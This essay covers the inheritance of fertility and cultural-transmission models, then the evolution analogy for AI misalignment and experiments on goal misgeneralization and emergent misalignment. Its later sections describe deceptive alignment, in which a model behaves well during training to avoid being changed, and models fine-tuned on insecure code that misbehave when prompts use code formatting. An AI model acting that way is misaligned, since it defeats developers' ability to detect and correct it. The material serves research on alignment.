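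Researchers could test this by comparing siblings when one left and the other stayed. If those who left consistently differed from those who stayed in genetic scores, or in personality measured before the decision, that would be much better evidence than differences between Amish people and the general public.

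## Models of cultural transmission, and why high-fertility groups may not be enough

A high-fertility group can lose its advantage if its children leave or if its members start having smaller families, as the Hutterites did. In models of cultural transmission, people learn ideas about family size partly from their parents and partly from everyone else, so these models cover both cases.

### How small families spread

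Researchers call learning from parents vertical transmission, learning from other adults such as teachers oblique, and learning from people of one's own generation horizontal. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, reviews models that combine these routes. If people learned only from their parents, a preference for small families would tend to die out, because the people who held it would have fewer children to teach, but oblique and horizontal transmission can allow it to persist.

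Suppose 20% of women want small families and have one daughter each, while the rest have two. If every daughter copies her mother, only 11% of the next generation will want small families. But if teachers, friends or television persuade a fifth of the daughters from larger families in each generation to want small ones, the share rises to 29% in the next generation and eventually settles at 40%. If half or more are persuaded, eventually all women will want small families, even though women who want them have half as many children.

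Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, suggested why the people others learn from might have small families. Prestigious positions are scarce, and competing for them takes time that could be spent raising children. Those who succeed become what they call cultural parents, people who pass on their habits and ideas to others. A childless headteacher, for example, may influence thousands of pupils, far more people than a mother of six usually does. Copying successful people is usually a good rule, since it is often hard to tell which of their habits made them successful, but it means that people may copy their small families too. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* summarises similar accounts, in which mass media and institutions also spread the habits of high-status people to everyone else.

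Colleran describes later models that examine when this can happen. Kendal and colleagues found that a preference for contraception can spread despite strong natural selection for high fertility, as long as people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to a large-family norm. In a model by Borenstein and colleagues, contact with better-educated groups spreads small families to groups with less schooling. Fogarty and colleagues predict that new norms will not reduce fertility where people have little chance to learn from their peers. That fits the high fertility of the Amish, who limit their contact with outsiders. The Hutterites also lived apart, but their fertility still fell.

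There is some direct evidence of social influence. According to the demographer Laura Bernardi, contact with family, friends and acquaintances affects when couples have their first child and how many children they consider ideal (summarised in PRB 2014). But it is hard to distinguish copying from a shared response to circumstances. If schooling becomes more valuable, neighbours may all have fewer children because they face the same costs. Colleran reports that studies of social networks have given mixed results on how much people learn about contraception from each other. She also points out that most of the models assume that high-status people have fewer children, so they can explain how small families spread but not why they first appeared.

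### Why low fertility might need new lifestyles

Even if low fertility spreads by copying, some people may be less inclined to copy it, and they will have more children. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) modelled this in *Correlations in fertility across generations*. They distinguish between preferences for low or high fertility, which children get from their parents, and lifestyles, which people can also copy from others. At the start of the model, 80% of the population prefers low fertility, though there may not yet be a lifestyle that lets them act on it.

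A simplified version shows why fertility falls and then recovers. Suppose women average three children until a lifestyle with 1.5 children appears, and the 80% who are open to it adopt it at once. The average drops to 1.8. The other 20% still have three children each, so they produce a third of the next generation. If daughters always share their mothers' preference, the average rises to 2.0, 2.25 and 2.5 over the next three generations.

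A second lifestyle can interrupt the recovery. When the average has reached 2.25 children, half the women are resistant to the first lifestyle. If a new lifestyle then appeals to 80% of them, only 10% of women will still have three children, and the average will fall to 1.65. Kolk and colleagues conclude that the resemblance between parents and children will raise fertility over time, but that today's low fertility may persist if new lifestyles keep arriving quickly.

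The effect of the second lifestyle depends on who resists it. In the example, resisting the first lifestyle gives no protection against the second. If the same women resisted both, the recovery would continue unaffected. Resistance to one lifestyle probably carries over only partly to the next, as with the shocks that Collins and Page discuss.

The results also depend on how often new lifestyles appear, which is hard to define. For example, living together without marrying, postponing children until after 30 and choosing to have none could count as three lifestyles or as parts of one. Vogl describes the paper as a stylised microsimulation, which means it simulates individual people who follow simple rules. The simulation can show that low fertility could last, but not how likely this is.

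### What happens to the genes of people who leave

High-fertility groups also affect the rest of the population through the people who leave them. *Religion, fertility and genes* (Rowthorn, 2011) models this by assuming that religious people have more children for purely cultural reasons. Genes matter in the model only because one variant makes its carriers more likely to become or remain religious.

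Leaving can make such a variant more common both inside and outside the group. For example, a religious community might have 100 children, 80 of whom carry the variant. If 10% of the carriers and 40% of the others leave, the group loses eight of each. Carriers then make up 86% of those who stay, up from 80%, and 50% of those who leave. If only 10% of outsiders carry the variant, the leavers make it more common outside too. Some of the leavers' descendants may later become religious, partly because of the variant, and have large families.

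In the model that Collins describes in *Heritability of religion and fertility*, the make-up of the population changes greatly within five to ten generations if religious people have two or three times as many children as others. If they have only 1.3 times as many, an initially rare gene variant for religiosity might take several hundred generations to become dominant. When people leave religion, the variant spreads more slowly, and the religious share of the population can fall greatly. But even if half of each generation leaves, most of the population carries the variant within 20 generations. According to *Model predicts 'religiosity gene' will dominate society* (2011), many people may remain secular in the long run, though nearly all of them will be carriers.

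Rowthorn told Live Science that the work was "a purely speculative exercise". Twenty generations is about 600 years, and religious families would have to stay larger than others for most of that time. The single variant is also a simplification. Varsity's *Evolving towards God?* cites estimates that genes account for about 40% of people's inclination to believe in God, but that influence is probably spread over a great many variants, as with other behavioural traits.

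More importantly, the variant could spread to nearly everyone without raising fertility much. Secular carriers have as few children as other secular people, so the variant raises the average only by making more people religious. That gain would last only as long as religious families stayed larger than secular ones.

### The retention condition

Even without genes, we can ask whether a high-fertility group will keep growing. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, derive a simple condition. They count only women, so that one daughter per woman is replacement level. If women in the group average F daughters, a share p of those daughters keep the group's high fertility, and nobody joins from outside, the group's size is multiplied by p × F each generation. It therefore grows only if

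p × F > 1.

For a community, p is close to the retention rate, but it is lower if some people stay but have small families. This table shows the fertility at which a group would stop growing, assuming that 2.1 children include, on average, one daughter who survives to adulthood.

| Share who keep high fertility | Daughters per woman | Children per woman |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.02 | 2.1 |
| 85% | 1.18 | 2.5 |
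| 60% | 1.67 | 3.5 |
| 33% | 3.00 | 6.3 |

A group averaging three daughters per woman would stop growing only if two-thirds of each generation left or adopted smaller families. If it kept 85%, it would multiply by 2.55 each generation, and its fertility would have to fall from over six children per woman to about 2.5 before growth stopped. Smaller declines in both fertility and retention could also stop growth. With 1.6 daughters per woman and 60% retention, for example, each generation would be 0.96 times the size of the last.

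The condition is much harder to meet for a large, moderate religious group. If its members average 2.2 children, it must keep 95% of those children to avoid shrinking. Arenberg and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger against the claim that religious people in general will raise the birth rate than against the claim that the strictest communities will.

### An example with movement in both directions

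People also adopt high fertility from outside, so Arenberg and colleagues consider a population with two types of women. High-fertility women average 1.2 daughters and low-fertility women 0.33. A daughter of a high-fertility mother has an 80% chance of having high fertility herself, while a daughter of a low-fertility mother has a 75% chance of having low fertility. Multiplying daughters by chances gives the number of daughters of each type per mother:

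| | Per high-fertility mother | Per low-fertility mother |
|---|---|---|
| High-fertility daughters | 0.80 × 1.2 = 0.96 | 0.25 × 0.33 = 0.0825 |
| Low-fertility daughters | 0.20 × 1.2 = 0.24 | 0.75 × 0.33 = 0.2475 |

These four numbers form a matrix that turns one generation into the next. After a few generations the mix of types settles down, and the whole population is then multiplied by the same factor each time. That factor, λ, is the larger solution of

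(0.96 − λ)(0.2475 − λ) = 0.0825 × 0.24,

which is about 0.987. High-fertility women by then make up about 75.5% of the population, and the average number of daughters is 0.755 × 1.2 + 0.245 × 0.33, which is again about 0.987. The population shrinks even though three-quarters of its women have above-replacement fertility.

Daughters' family sizes also strongly resemble their mothers' in this example. Daughters of high-fertility mothers average 1.03 daughters and those of low-fertility mothers average 0.55, so 55% of the difference between the mothers carries over. By comparison, the surveys and registers described earlier mostly found a correlation of 0.10 to 0.20. A strong link between mothers' and daughters' family sizes therefore does not guarantee a growing population.

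This example shows that decline is possible, but not that it is likely. At 1.3% per generation, the population would take about 1,500 years to halve, and it would grow instead if high-fertility mothers passed on their fertility 82% of the time rather than 80%.

The assumption that the chance of switching is fixed is also debatable. As high-fertility families become more common, their children will meet fewer people with small families and may be less likely to copy them. In Kolk and colleagues' model with a single lifestyle, where transmission depends on the make-up of the population, high fertility eventually takes over completely. Arenberg and colleagues also tried versions in which transmission depends on how common each type is, including one with two parents, and these could still produce a long-term decline. So the outcome depends on how strongly retention responds to a group's share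 of the population. A growing group might also find it harder to stay apart from everyone else, which would lower retention.

### Whether high-fertility groups are keeping their fertility

Retention would not matter if high-fertility groups stopped having large families. Arenberg and colleagues looked for signs of this in surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, which have nearly 45% of the world's population and 60% of its births. In all but two countries, women born in the late 1980s had fewer children by age 30, on average, than women born in the early 1950s. Women could have been having children later rather than having fewer, but the researchers found the same decline at older ages in the cohorts old enough to check.

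In India, fertility fell in all 16 groups of women defined by region (north or south), residence (urban or rural), religion (Muslim or non-Muslim) and education (some or none). In the United States, completed fertility fell by about 20% between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, both among those who attended religious services and among those who did not. Religious women still had more children, but the share of Americans who described themselves as religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

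These figures are good evidence that large groups with high fertility tend to follow the general decline, but we can learn little from them about small, strict communities. If 1% of rural women in southern India belonged to a sect that still averaged seven children, the sect would barely raise the average for all rural women there. Amish fertility, for example, has changed little over several decades in which American fertility fell.

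### Whether one group is enough

One reply is that a single group with high retention and lasting high fertility would be enough, however small it was at first, and the mathematics supports this. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of a population, averages three daughters per woman and keeps 80% of them, while everyone else, including those who leave the group, averages 0.75 daughters. The total population falls to about 35% of its original size after five generations and then starts to grow. By the seventh generation, the group is a majority. Arenberg and colleagues accept that such groups may yet arise.

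The reply depends on the group's customs surviving for about 200 years, or seven generations. Suppose there is a 20% chance in each generation that a group permanently gives up large families. It has a 21% chance of keeping them for seven generations. With ten such groups, the chance that at least one keeps them that long is 90%, if the groups change independently. If a single shock, such as the end of public support or easy access to the internet, could affect all ten, having more groups offers much less protection. Even for ten independent groups, the chance that at least one keeps large families for 20 generations is only 11%, unless new groups form or some are much more stable than others.

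Some groups may keep more of their young people as they grow. In a comment on *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a reader cites work by Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran in which the share of young Amish people who leave fell from 18–24% to 10–15%. For a group with three daughters per woman, that drop raises growth from about 2.4-fold to 2.6-fold per generation. Retention can't exceed 100%, so any further gain would be small compared with the loss if families shrank.

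Researchers could get better evidence by following several high-fertility communities over many birth cohorts and recording completed family size and whether each child stayed. Existing figures often cover only current members, so they omit the family sizes of people who left. High fertility depends on the community if people who leave have small families. But if they and their children still have more children than their new neighbours, some of the high fertility persists without the community's support, for genetic or family reasons.

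Researchers would also need to see how communities respond to new pressures. If the same families kept having many children through changes as different as cheap contraception, expensive housing and smartphones, that would suggest a general resistance to low fertility, in which case new lifestyles would no longer delay a rebound. If each change affected different families, low fertility could last much longer. Researchers should study groups whose fertility has already fallen, such as the Hutterites, as closely as those that still have large families, because looking only at the latter would make high fertility seem more durable than it is.

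## The argument from evolution to misaligned AI, and whether ongoing selection weakens it

People who worry about advanced AI often cite human evolution as a warning that a system trained for one goal might pursue another. Continuing selection on fertility is relevant to this argument because it could make the mismatch between what selection favoured and what people want temporary.

### The argument

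*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced much of the vocabulary of this debate. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through options for ones that score well on some objective. The procedure that trains a neural network is an optimiser, usually a form of gradient descent, which improves the network's score by making many small changes to its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The trained network may become an optimiser too, for instance if it compares possible plans. Its objective will then be one that led to good scores in training, which may differ from the one that training rewarded.

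In their example, developers reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will both score perfectly. If the developers then move the agents to a maze with blue doors and red objects, the second agent will competently navigate to the red objects instead of the doors.

Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to the training procedure and the human brain to the trained network. Together with the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, their account gives the following argument:

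1. Natural selection favoured genes whose carriers left more descendants.
2. The minds it produced do not mainly want descendants. They want things that used to lead to descendants, such as sex, status and the company of children.
3. When circumstances changed, people used new tools, including contraception, to get those things while having few children or none.
4. Training an AI system is similar in the relevant ways, because it selects for good performance without directly specifying what the system will pursue.
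5. Training for a target therefore need not produce a system that pursues it, and the difference may appear only in new circumstances.

The second premise is hard to dispute. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* describes hypothetical agents who care only about inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the success of relatives as well as a person's own children. They would have sex only to reproduce, and eat only because they had worked out that food helps their fitness. Grandmothers would babysit, and kill themselves once they became a burden.

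How much follows from the analogy is more controversial. Hubinger and colleagues call it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares makes the modest claim that people trade genetic fitness against other things, and the stronger claim that if an AI system valued goodness only in the way people value genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay that disputes the book, the analogy is their main argument that gradient descent-based methods for alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend) are doomed.

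Continuing selection can't refute the modest claim, because contraception has already separated sex from reproduction. But selection matters for the stronger claims, which depend on how large the mismatch is and how long it lasts.

### The case that selection will correct the mismatch

Effective contraception has been widely available for only two or three generations, and selection is still operating. People who want large families pass on more genes directly to the next generation than people who have no children. Judging evolution by birth rates in 2026 may therefore be premature, like judging a training run just after its data have changed.

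Jacob Cannell makes a version of this case in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities improve suddenly and its alignment fails to keep up. Cannell points out that some people consciously want many descendants. If other drives stopped producing enough children, the genes behind that wish would become more common. One commenter on his essay describes natural selection as "error correcting" and suggests that people might come to enjoy having children more than sex.

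The evidence in earlier sections supports the basic mechanism, but selection changes only the part of the difference in fertility that people reliably inherit. Parents do not simply replace people without children. A childless woman's siblings carry many of the same genetic variants and may have children, and every generation of parents produces some children who will remain childless.

### Whether selection is fast enough

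The most common reply is that correction by selection takes generations, while technology changes within decades. The measured rates mostly support this. The earlier estimate for lasting genetic influences was 0.04 children per generation. At that rate, raising the Danish women's average from 1.68 to replacement level would take about ten generations, or 300 years. It would take about three generations if heritability is 22% and gains accumulate fully.

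Both calculations assume that nothing else changes. Selection would take about five generations at the slower rate, or one and a half at the faster one, just to offset the fall in the European Union's fertility between 2015 and 2024.

A simple model shows how the speed of correction and the speed of change interact. Let g be the size of the mismatch, v the amount that new circumstances add to it in each round, and k the share of the existing mismatch that selection or training removes. Then

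next g = (1 − k)g + v,

and g eventually settles at v / k. If v is 0.1 and correction removes 5% of the mismatch per round, g settles at 2. If correction removes 50%, it settles at 0.2. If circumstances stop changing, v is zero and the mismatch disappears in either case, though at 5% per round it takes about 14 rounds to halve.

We can infer little about the value of k for AI from the length of human generations. Developers can update a network thousands of times a day, so correction could keep up with rapid change. The slowness of human evolution is a good reason to doubt that selection will soon restore high birth rates, but it is only weak evidence that further training will fail.

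Selection can correct the mismatch over centuries because low fertility shrinks a population gradually, and families that keep having children continue while others die out. If an AI system caused irreversible harm, there would be no later round in which to correct the mistake, however fast the system's training was.

### New proxies in place of old ones

Selection could restore high fertility without making anyone want to spread their genes. It favours whatever leads to more children in current conditions. That seems to include variants linked to earlier first births, shorter schooling and impulsive behaviour, and perhaps an inherited attraction to religion or a stronger wish for a baby. Each is another proxy that goes along with reproduction only in some circumstances.

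In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect most parents would eventually welcome it, even though it would end their genetic line. People who love children would keep having them after the invention of contraception, but that love would not stop them from replacing their children's DNA.

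The thought experiment shows that liking children is different from wanting to spread genes, but not that the difference would matter in more ordinary circumstances. Some proxies, such as a strong wish for children, should stay more reliable than others when the environment changes, and repeated changes should favour them.

But selection needs time to act between changes in the environment. The rough estimate from Danish twins given earlier, which is probably too high, was that selection shifts people towards trying for a child at younger ages by 0.08 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, a shift of one standard deviation would take more than 12 generations. In that time, changes in work, housing and technology would probably repeatedly alter which traits lead to large families.

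Further training can also replace one proxy with another. If developers retrained the red-seeking agent in mazes with blue doors and red furniture, it would stop going to red objects. It might learn to look for doors, or for tall rectangles with handles. Both goals would score equally well until the agent came across a sliding door or a wardrobe.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* describes dogs as a fairly reassuring example of deliberate selection, because breeders produced animals that are friendly to people and rarely attack unprompted. But the essay also describes a scenario in which superintelligent dogs replace humanity with more attentive owners. Dogs' friendliness towards their owners has worked well while dogs have had limited power, but it might not lead them to protect people if they could create companions they liked better.

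### Whether people could end the process first

People understand evolution and can alter the conditions under which it operates, so they might change how they reproduce before selection has had much effect. The treatment that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine is an extreme example, but choosing embryos or editing genes could also change which variants children inherit.

At the measured rates, selection is slow enough for human decisions to overtake it. Ten generations is about 300 years, and 300 years ago nobody had described a gene. But nobody can say when genetic and reproductive technologies will become common, and they might speed up re-adaptation instead of stopping it. Parents could choose variants linked to a wish for children, or new fertility treatments could make large families easier.

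An AI system could obstruct correction more directly. If it understood its training, it might behave as its developers wanted in order to avoid being changed, a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Training would then change it little, because it would already be getting good scores. People can't avoid natural selection this way, because selection acts on the number of children they actually have.

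### Humans as an evolutionary success

Cannell disputes the premise, accepted in the replies so far, that evolution failed to produce minds that pursue its target. He measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and says that humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than 10,000 to one. If intelligence tended to turn minds against reproduction, he would expect to find evidence of other intelligent species that had died out. He concludes that the evolution of human intelligence was a success for alignment.

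Critics in the comments on his essay reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, whatever happens to the total. Suppose carriers of a variant always have 5% more children than non-carriers, but the variant also harms everyone around them, so that families are 30% smaller once everyone has it. Selection will spread the variant even as the population shrinks. By this relative standard, the number of children people have should be compared with the number they could have. Sperm banks pay men to donate, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, and a man with 200 children by donation has a hundred times the reproductive success of a man with two. Yet few men seek out sperm banks to have as many children as possible.

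Cannell answers that the exact definition doesn't matter, because humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. That is a fair answer to whether misalignment must lead to extinction, but his measure is too coarse to assess low birth rates. If each generation were 70% as large as the last, the world's population would fall from about eight billion to roughly 230 million in ten generations, and by his figures humans would still outnumber a typical great ape species by hundreds to one.

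His argument also concerns a species, in which people who have many children offset those who have none. AI systems with different goals might offset one another in a similar way, but if one system gained most of the power, its goals would matter much more than the average goals of the group.

Katja Grace defines success even more broadly in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2023). In her view, natural selection in its widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, ideas, tools and rocks. She thinks humanity may prove surprisingly successful by this standard, because it could last a very long time and spread to other galaxies, but she also sees a large chance that people will destroy themselves.

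One commenter on her essay objects that survival helps with almost any goal. Someone who wants to make music or explore the galaxy must stay alive to do it, so humanity's interest in surviving is weak evidence that humans came to value what selection favors. An AI system might likewise be very good at surviving without wanting anything its developers intended it to want.

A related danger is choosing the measure after seeing the result. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, dynomight calls this painting the target around the arrow, and recommends looking at goals that were strongly and durably linked to reproduction in ancestral conditions. People still try hard to achieve one such goal, avoiding starvation, so at least some of the aims that selection favoured have lasted well in modern conditions. Low birth rates are the best-known counterexample, but they are only part of the evidence.

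### Whether fitness was ever the target

Another objection is that fitness is a measure of selection, not its target. If a breeder lets only the lightest moths reproduce, genes for light colour will have high fitness. But the breeder is selecting for colour, so the selection has not failed if the moths have no wish to breed. Similarly, human environments favoured many particular traits, such as sexual desire and attachment to children, and most people still have them.

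Parents also limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by neglecting or killing infants. Selection may therefore have favoured a disposition to weigh children against other things, with different results in different circumstances. People who now choose small families could be acting on that same disposition under new conditions.

Defenders of the analogy can accept all of this, because their argument requires only drives general enough to produce new behaviour, not a single, unchanging target. Curiosity might once have helped people find edible plants, and it now leads some to spend their lives on abstract mathematics. A drive can stay the same while its effect on reproduction changes. This reply preserves the modest claim that training need not produce the intended goal. The objection does more damage to the idea that human values broke down completely, because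 people's main drives seem to have changed much less than their birth rates.

The objection also suggests comparing AI training to selective breeding instead of natural selection. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that developers resemble breeders because they choose the examples and rewards that shape a model. They can also use training to give a model a detailed concept of human welfare, whereas genes cannot directly encode a concept of genetic fitness. But the essay acknowledges that understanding a goal does not guarantee pursuing it. For example, people have long understood what grandchildren are, but few make it their main aim to have as many as possible.

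### Evolution and learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope objects that evolution did not train people's minds the way gradient descent trains a network. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* uses a program that plays Pac-Man to explain the two levels of training. One algorithm chooses the moves, and another edits the first so that it plays better. Evolution similarly edited the brain's algorithm, but a brain goes on learning after birth.

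Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, emphasises how much human learning happens within a lifetime. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution makes one small change to the genes. Each person's learning disappears at death, apart from what culture passes on. Developers normally train AI systems differently, using gradient descent to directly adjust the same network that will later act.

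Pope therefore treats ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs. People today have similar genes to their ancestors, but their brains learned values from a different environment, rather than learning them on the savannah and then encountering contraception. A change in behaviour between the two runs does not show how one trained system will behave when its circumstances change.

This has some merit, but it does not fit every case. Many women who started taking the pill in the 1960s had grown up without it, so some of the change occurred in people whose drives had already developed. But adults continue to learn, so even these women are not a clear example of a finished system in a new environment.

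Pope's objection also weakens the optimistic argument from ongoing selection. If the human mismatch provides no evidence about how AI goals generalise, its slow correction provides no evidence about how well further training will repair those goals. The mismatch and its correction both involve changes to the genes that build new brains, not direct changes to an existing mind.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a character argues that evolution is the only example of an outer optimisation process producing general intelligence. This is one reason people still return to evolution, but we cannot tell from a single example which of its features caused the result.

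### What correction would require in an AI system

Selection can correct low fertility only because it continues to change the population, the number of children people have provides feedback from the modern environment, and people differ in heritable ways. The table shows how far these three conditions hold for AI. Its last column describes a model whose parameters stay fixed after release.

| Condition | Human population | Model in training | Deployed model |
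|---|---|---|---|
| Continued updating | Yes, each generation | Yes, at each training step | No, unless developers retrain it |
| Feedback from the new environment | Yes, through births | Only if training covers the new situations | Developers may receive it, but the model's parameters do not change |
| Variation to select on | Yes, partly heritable | Yes, in the behaviour it tries; less necessary when developers supply the right answers | Little or none between identical copies |

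Continued updating is useless without the right feedback. A basic gradient descent step is

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient of the loss,

where the loss measures how badly the model performs and η sets the size of the step. The gradient shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. If the red-seeking agent already reaches every door, its loss is as low as it can be and the gradient is close to zero. Further training in the same mazes will not correct its goal. Blue doors would reveal the mistake, and the gradient would then start to change the agent.

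Developers have an advantage over ancestral evolution. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that evolution could not penalise a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can penalise a model's unwanted behaviour. They can also deliberately create unusual situations, but they have to think of those situations or discover them through testing, and the mistake has to show in the model's behaviour when it encounters them.

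Natural selection needs people who already differ, whereas gradient descent can calculate a useful change to a single network without a population of models. However, when developers train a model by rewarding its own attempts, it must sometimes try something better, because if it always makes the same mistake, there is no better attempt to reward. Developers can avoid this problem by showing the model correct examples.

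A deployed model with fixed parameters cannot correct itself in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues point out that after training, a model's behaviour no longer depends directly on the training objective. Its behaviour may vary between conversations, but those differences do not accumulate in its parameters. A million identical copies with the same faulty goal also include no group like the Amish that could grow because it responds differently to the new environment.

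Developers can restore the missing conditions by collecting records of failures and retraining the model, or by replacing it with a better version. Whether this helps depends on what they reward. The number of children a person has is very close to what natural selection acts on, but a user's approval can be a poor measure of how well an AI system has behaved. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* gives the example of a model that supports a distressed user's delusions because its training also rewarded it for being enjoyable to talk to. More training with the same reward could make that behaviour more common.

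## Experiments on whether further training removes a wrong goal

Researchers have tested how well further training corrects a wrong goal. They train a system so that it acquires a known proxy or bad habit, change the training, and then check its behaviour in situations the training did not cover. The last step matters most, because a system that does well on its new training examples may have a corrected goal, or may have changed its behaviour only in situations the training covered.

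### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created a real case like the red-door example. They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

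When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still dodged the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but used them for the wrong goal. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, so it had apparently learned to move right rather than to look for the wall or the coin.

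An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the 59% might have been mistaken for evidence that the agent had partly learned to seek the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different proportions of levels. Moving the coin in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, made agents much less likely to run past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported a separate replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

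These results concern preventing agents from learning to run right instead of seeking the coin. No agent that had already learned to run right was retrained with moved coins, so the experiments do not show how quickly retraining would correct an established proxy. The 2023 replication comes closer to testing this. A second agent kept learning in levels with moved coins, without any information about rewards there, and turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

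### Choosing levels that expose the mistake

Two per cent is not a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner still earns about 99% of the possible reward. Training that stops within 2% of the best possible score can therefore leave the wrong goal in place.

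With randomly chosen mazes, the mouse kept heading for the corner until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese somewhere else. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but only 1% in a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish. Training for much longer on the same mixture of levels helped only slightly in the dish game.

The researchers compared this with training that seeks out the levels where the agent does badly. For each level they calculated

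regret = best achievable reward − reward the agent gets.

The program stores levels with high regret and trains the agent on them more often. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on more and more of those mazes. In the corner game, this worked when only 1% of the original mazes exposed the mistake. The best version still worked in all three games when far fewer levels exposed it, down to one in 100,000.

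That version used the best achievable reward for every level, which developers of more complex systems rarely know. When the program had to estimate that reward in the game with keys and chests, the most flexible method did worse than choosing levels at random. If none of the original levels exposed the mistake, the method worked only when the program could edit levels to create some that did.

### Reversing misalignment in language models

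Researchers can identify a game-playing agent's goal fairly easily by moving the coin, but they have to infer a language model's goal from many different answers. Much of the recent work concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples.

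At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned the company's GPT-4o model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then sometimes gave malicious or illegal advice in reply to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned it again on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 updates with four examples each, secure code had reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

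Some effects of the first training remained. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. In a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 updates. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from another field mainly suppress the spread of misalignment, while good examples from the same field do more to reverse what the model originally learned.

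Part of the apparent speed of correction may come from how researchers choose their examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly switched a 14-billion-parameter model between training on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to correct it, and it then stayed well behaved even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid correction disappeared, and they could make the corrected model misaligned again. They tested only one model, but their result shows that a model's response to a superficial feature of its training data can look like a change of goal.

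Emergent misalignment is also less general than the first studies suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and it appeared late in training. Stopping earlier prevented it while preserving an average of 93% of performance on the intended task. The fact that such a fragile effect can be reversed quickly is therefore weak evidence that developers could easily correct a goal that a model had acquired over a long period of training.

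Continued training can also undo a correction. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) fine-tuned a model while penalising internal features associated with misalignment. This prevented misalignment during one pass through the training data, but misalignment returned with longer training, apparently through other internal mechanisms.

### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

A model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its earlier bad training. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and on helpful, harmless conversations, either mixed together or one after the other. They then asked it eight general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer like code. The table shows how often it gave misaligned answers.

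| Training | Ordinary questions | Same questions with code formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |

Mixing in good examples hid the misalignment on ordinary questions but left a large effect in the coding format. Training on good conversations afterwards removed far more of it, and seems to have removed most of the misalignment even in the coding format. The remaining 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400 (three models, eight questions and 100 answers to each). The researchers found the same pattern in other models and with a different set of good examples, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

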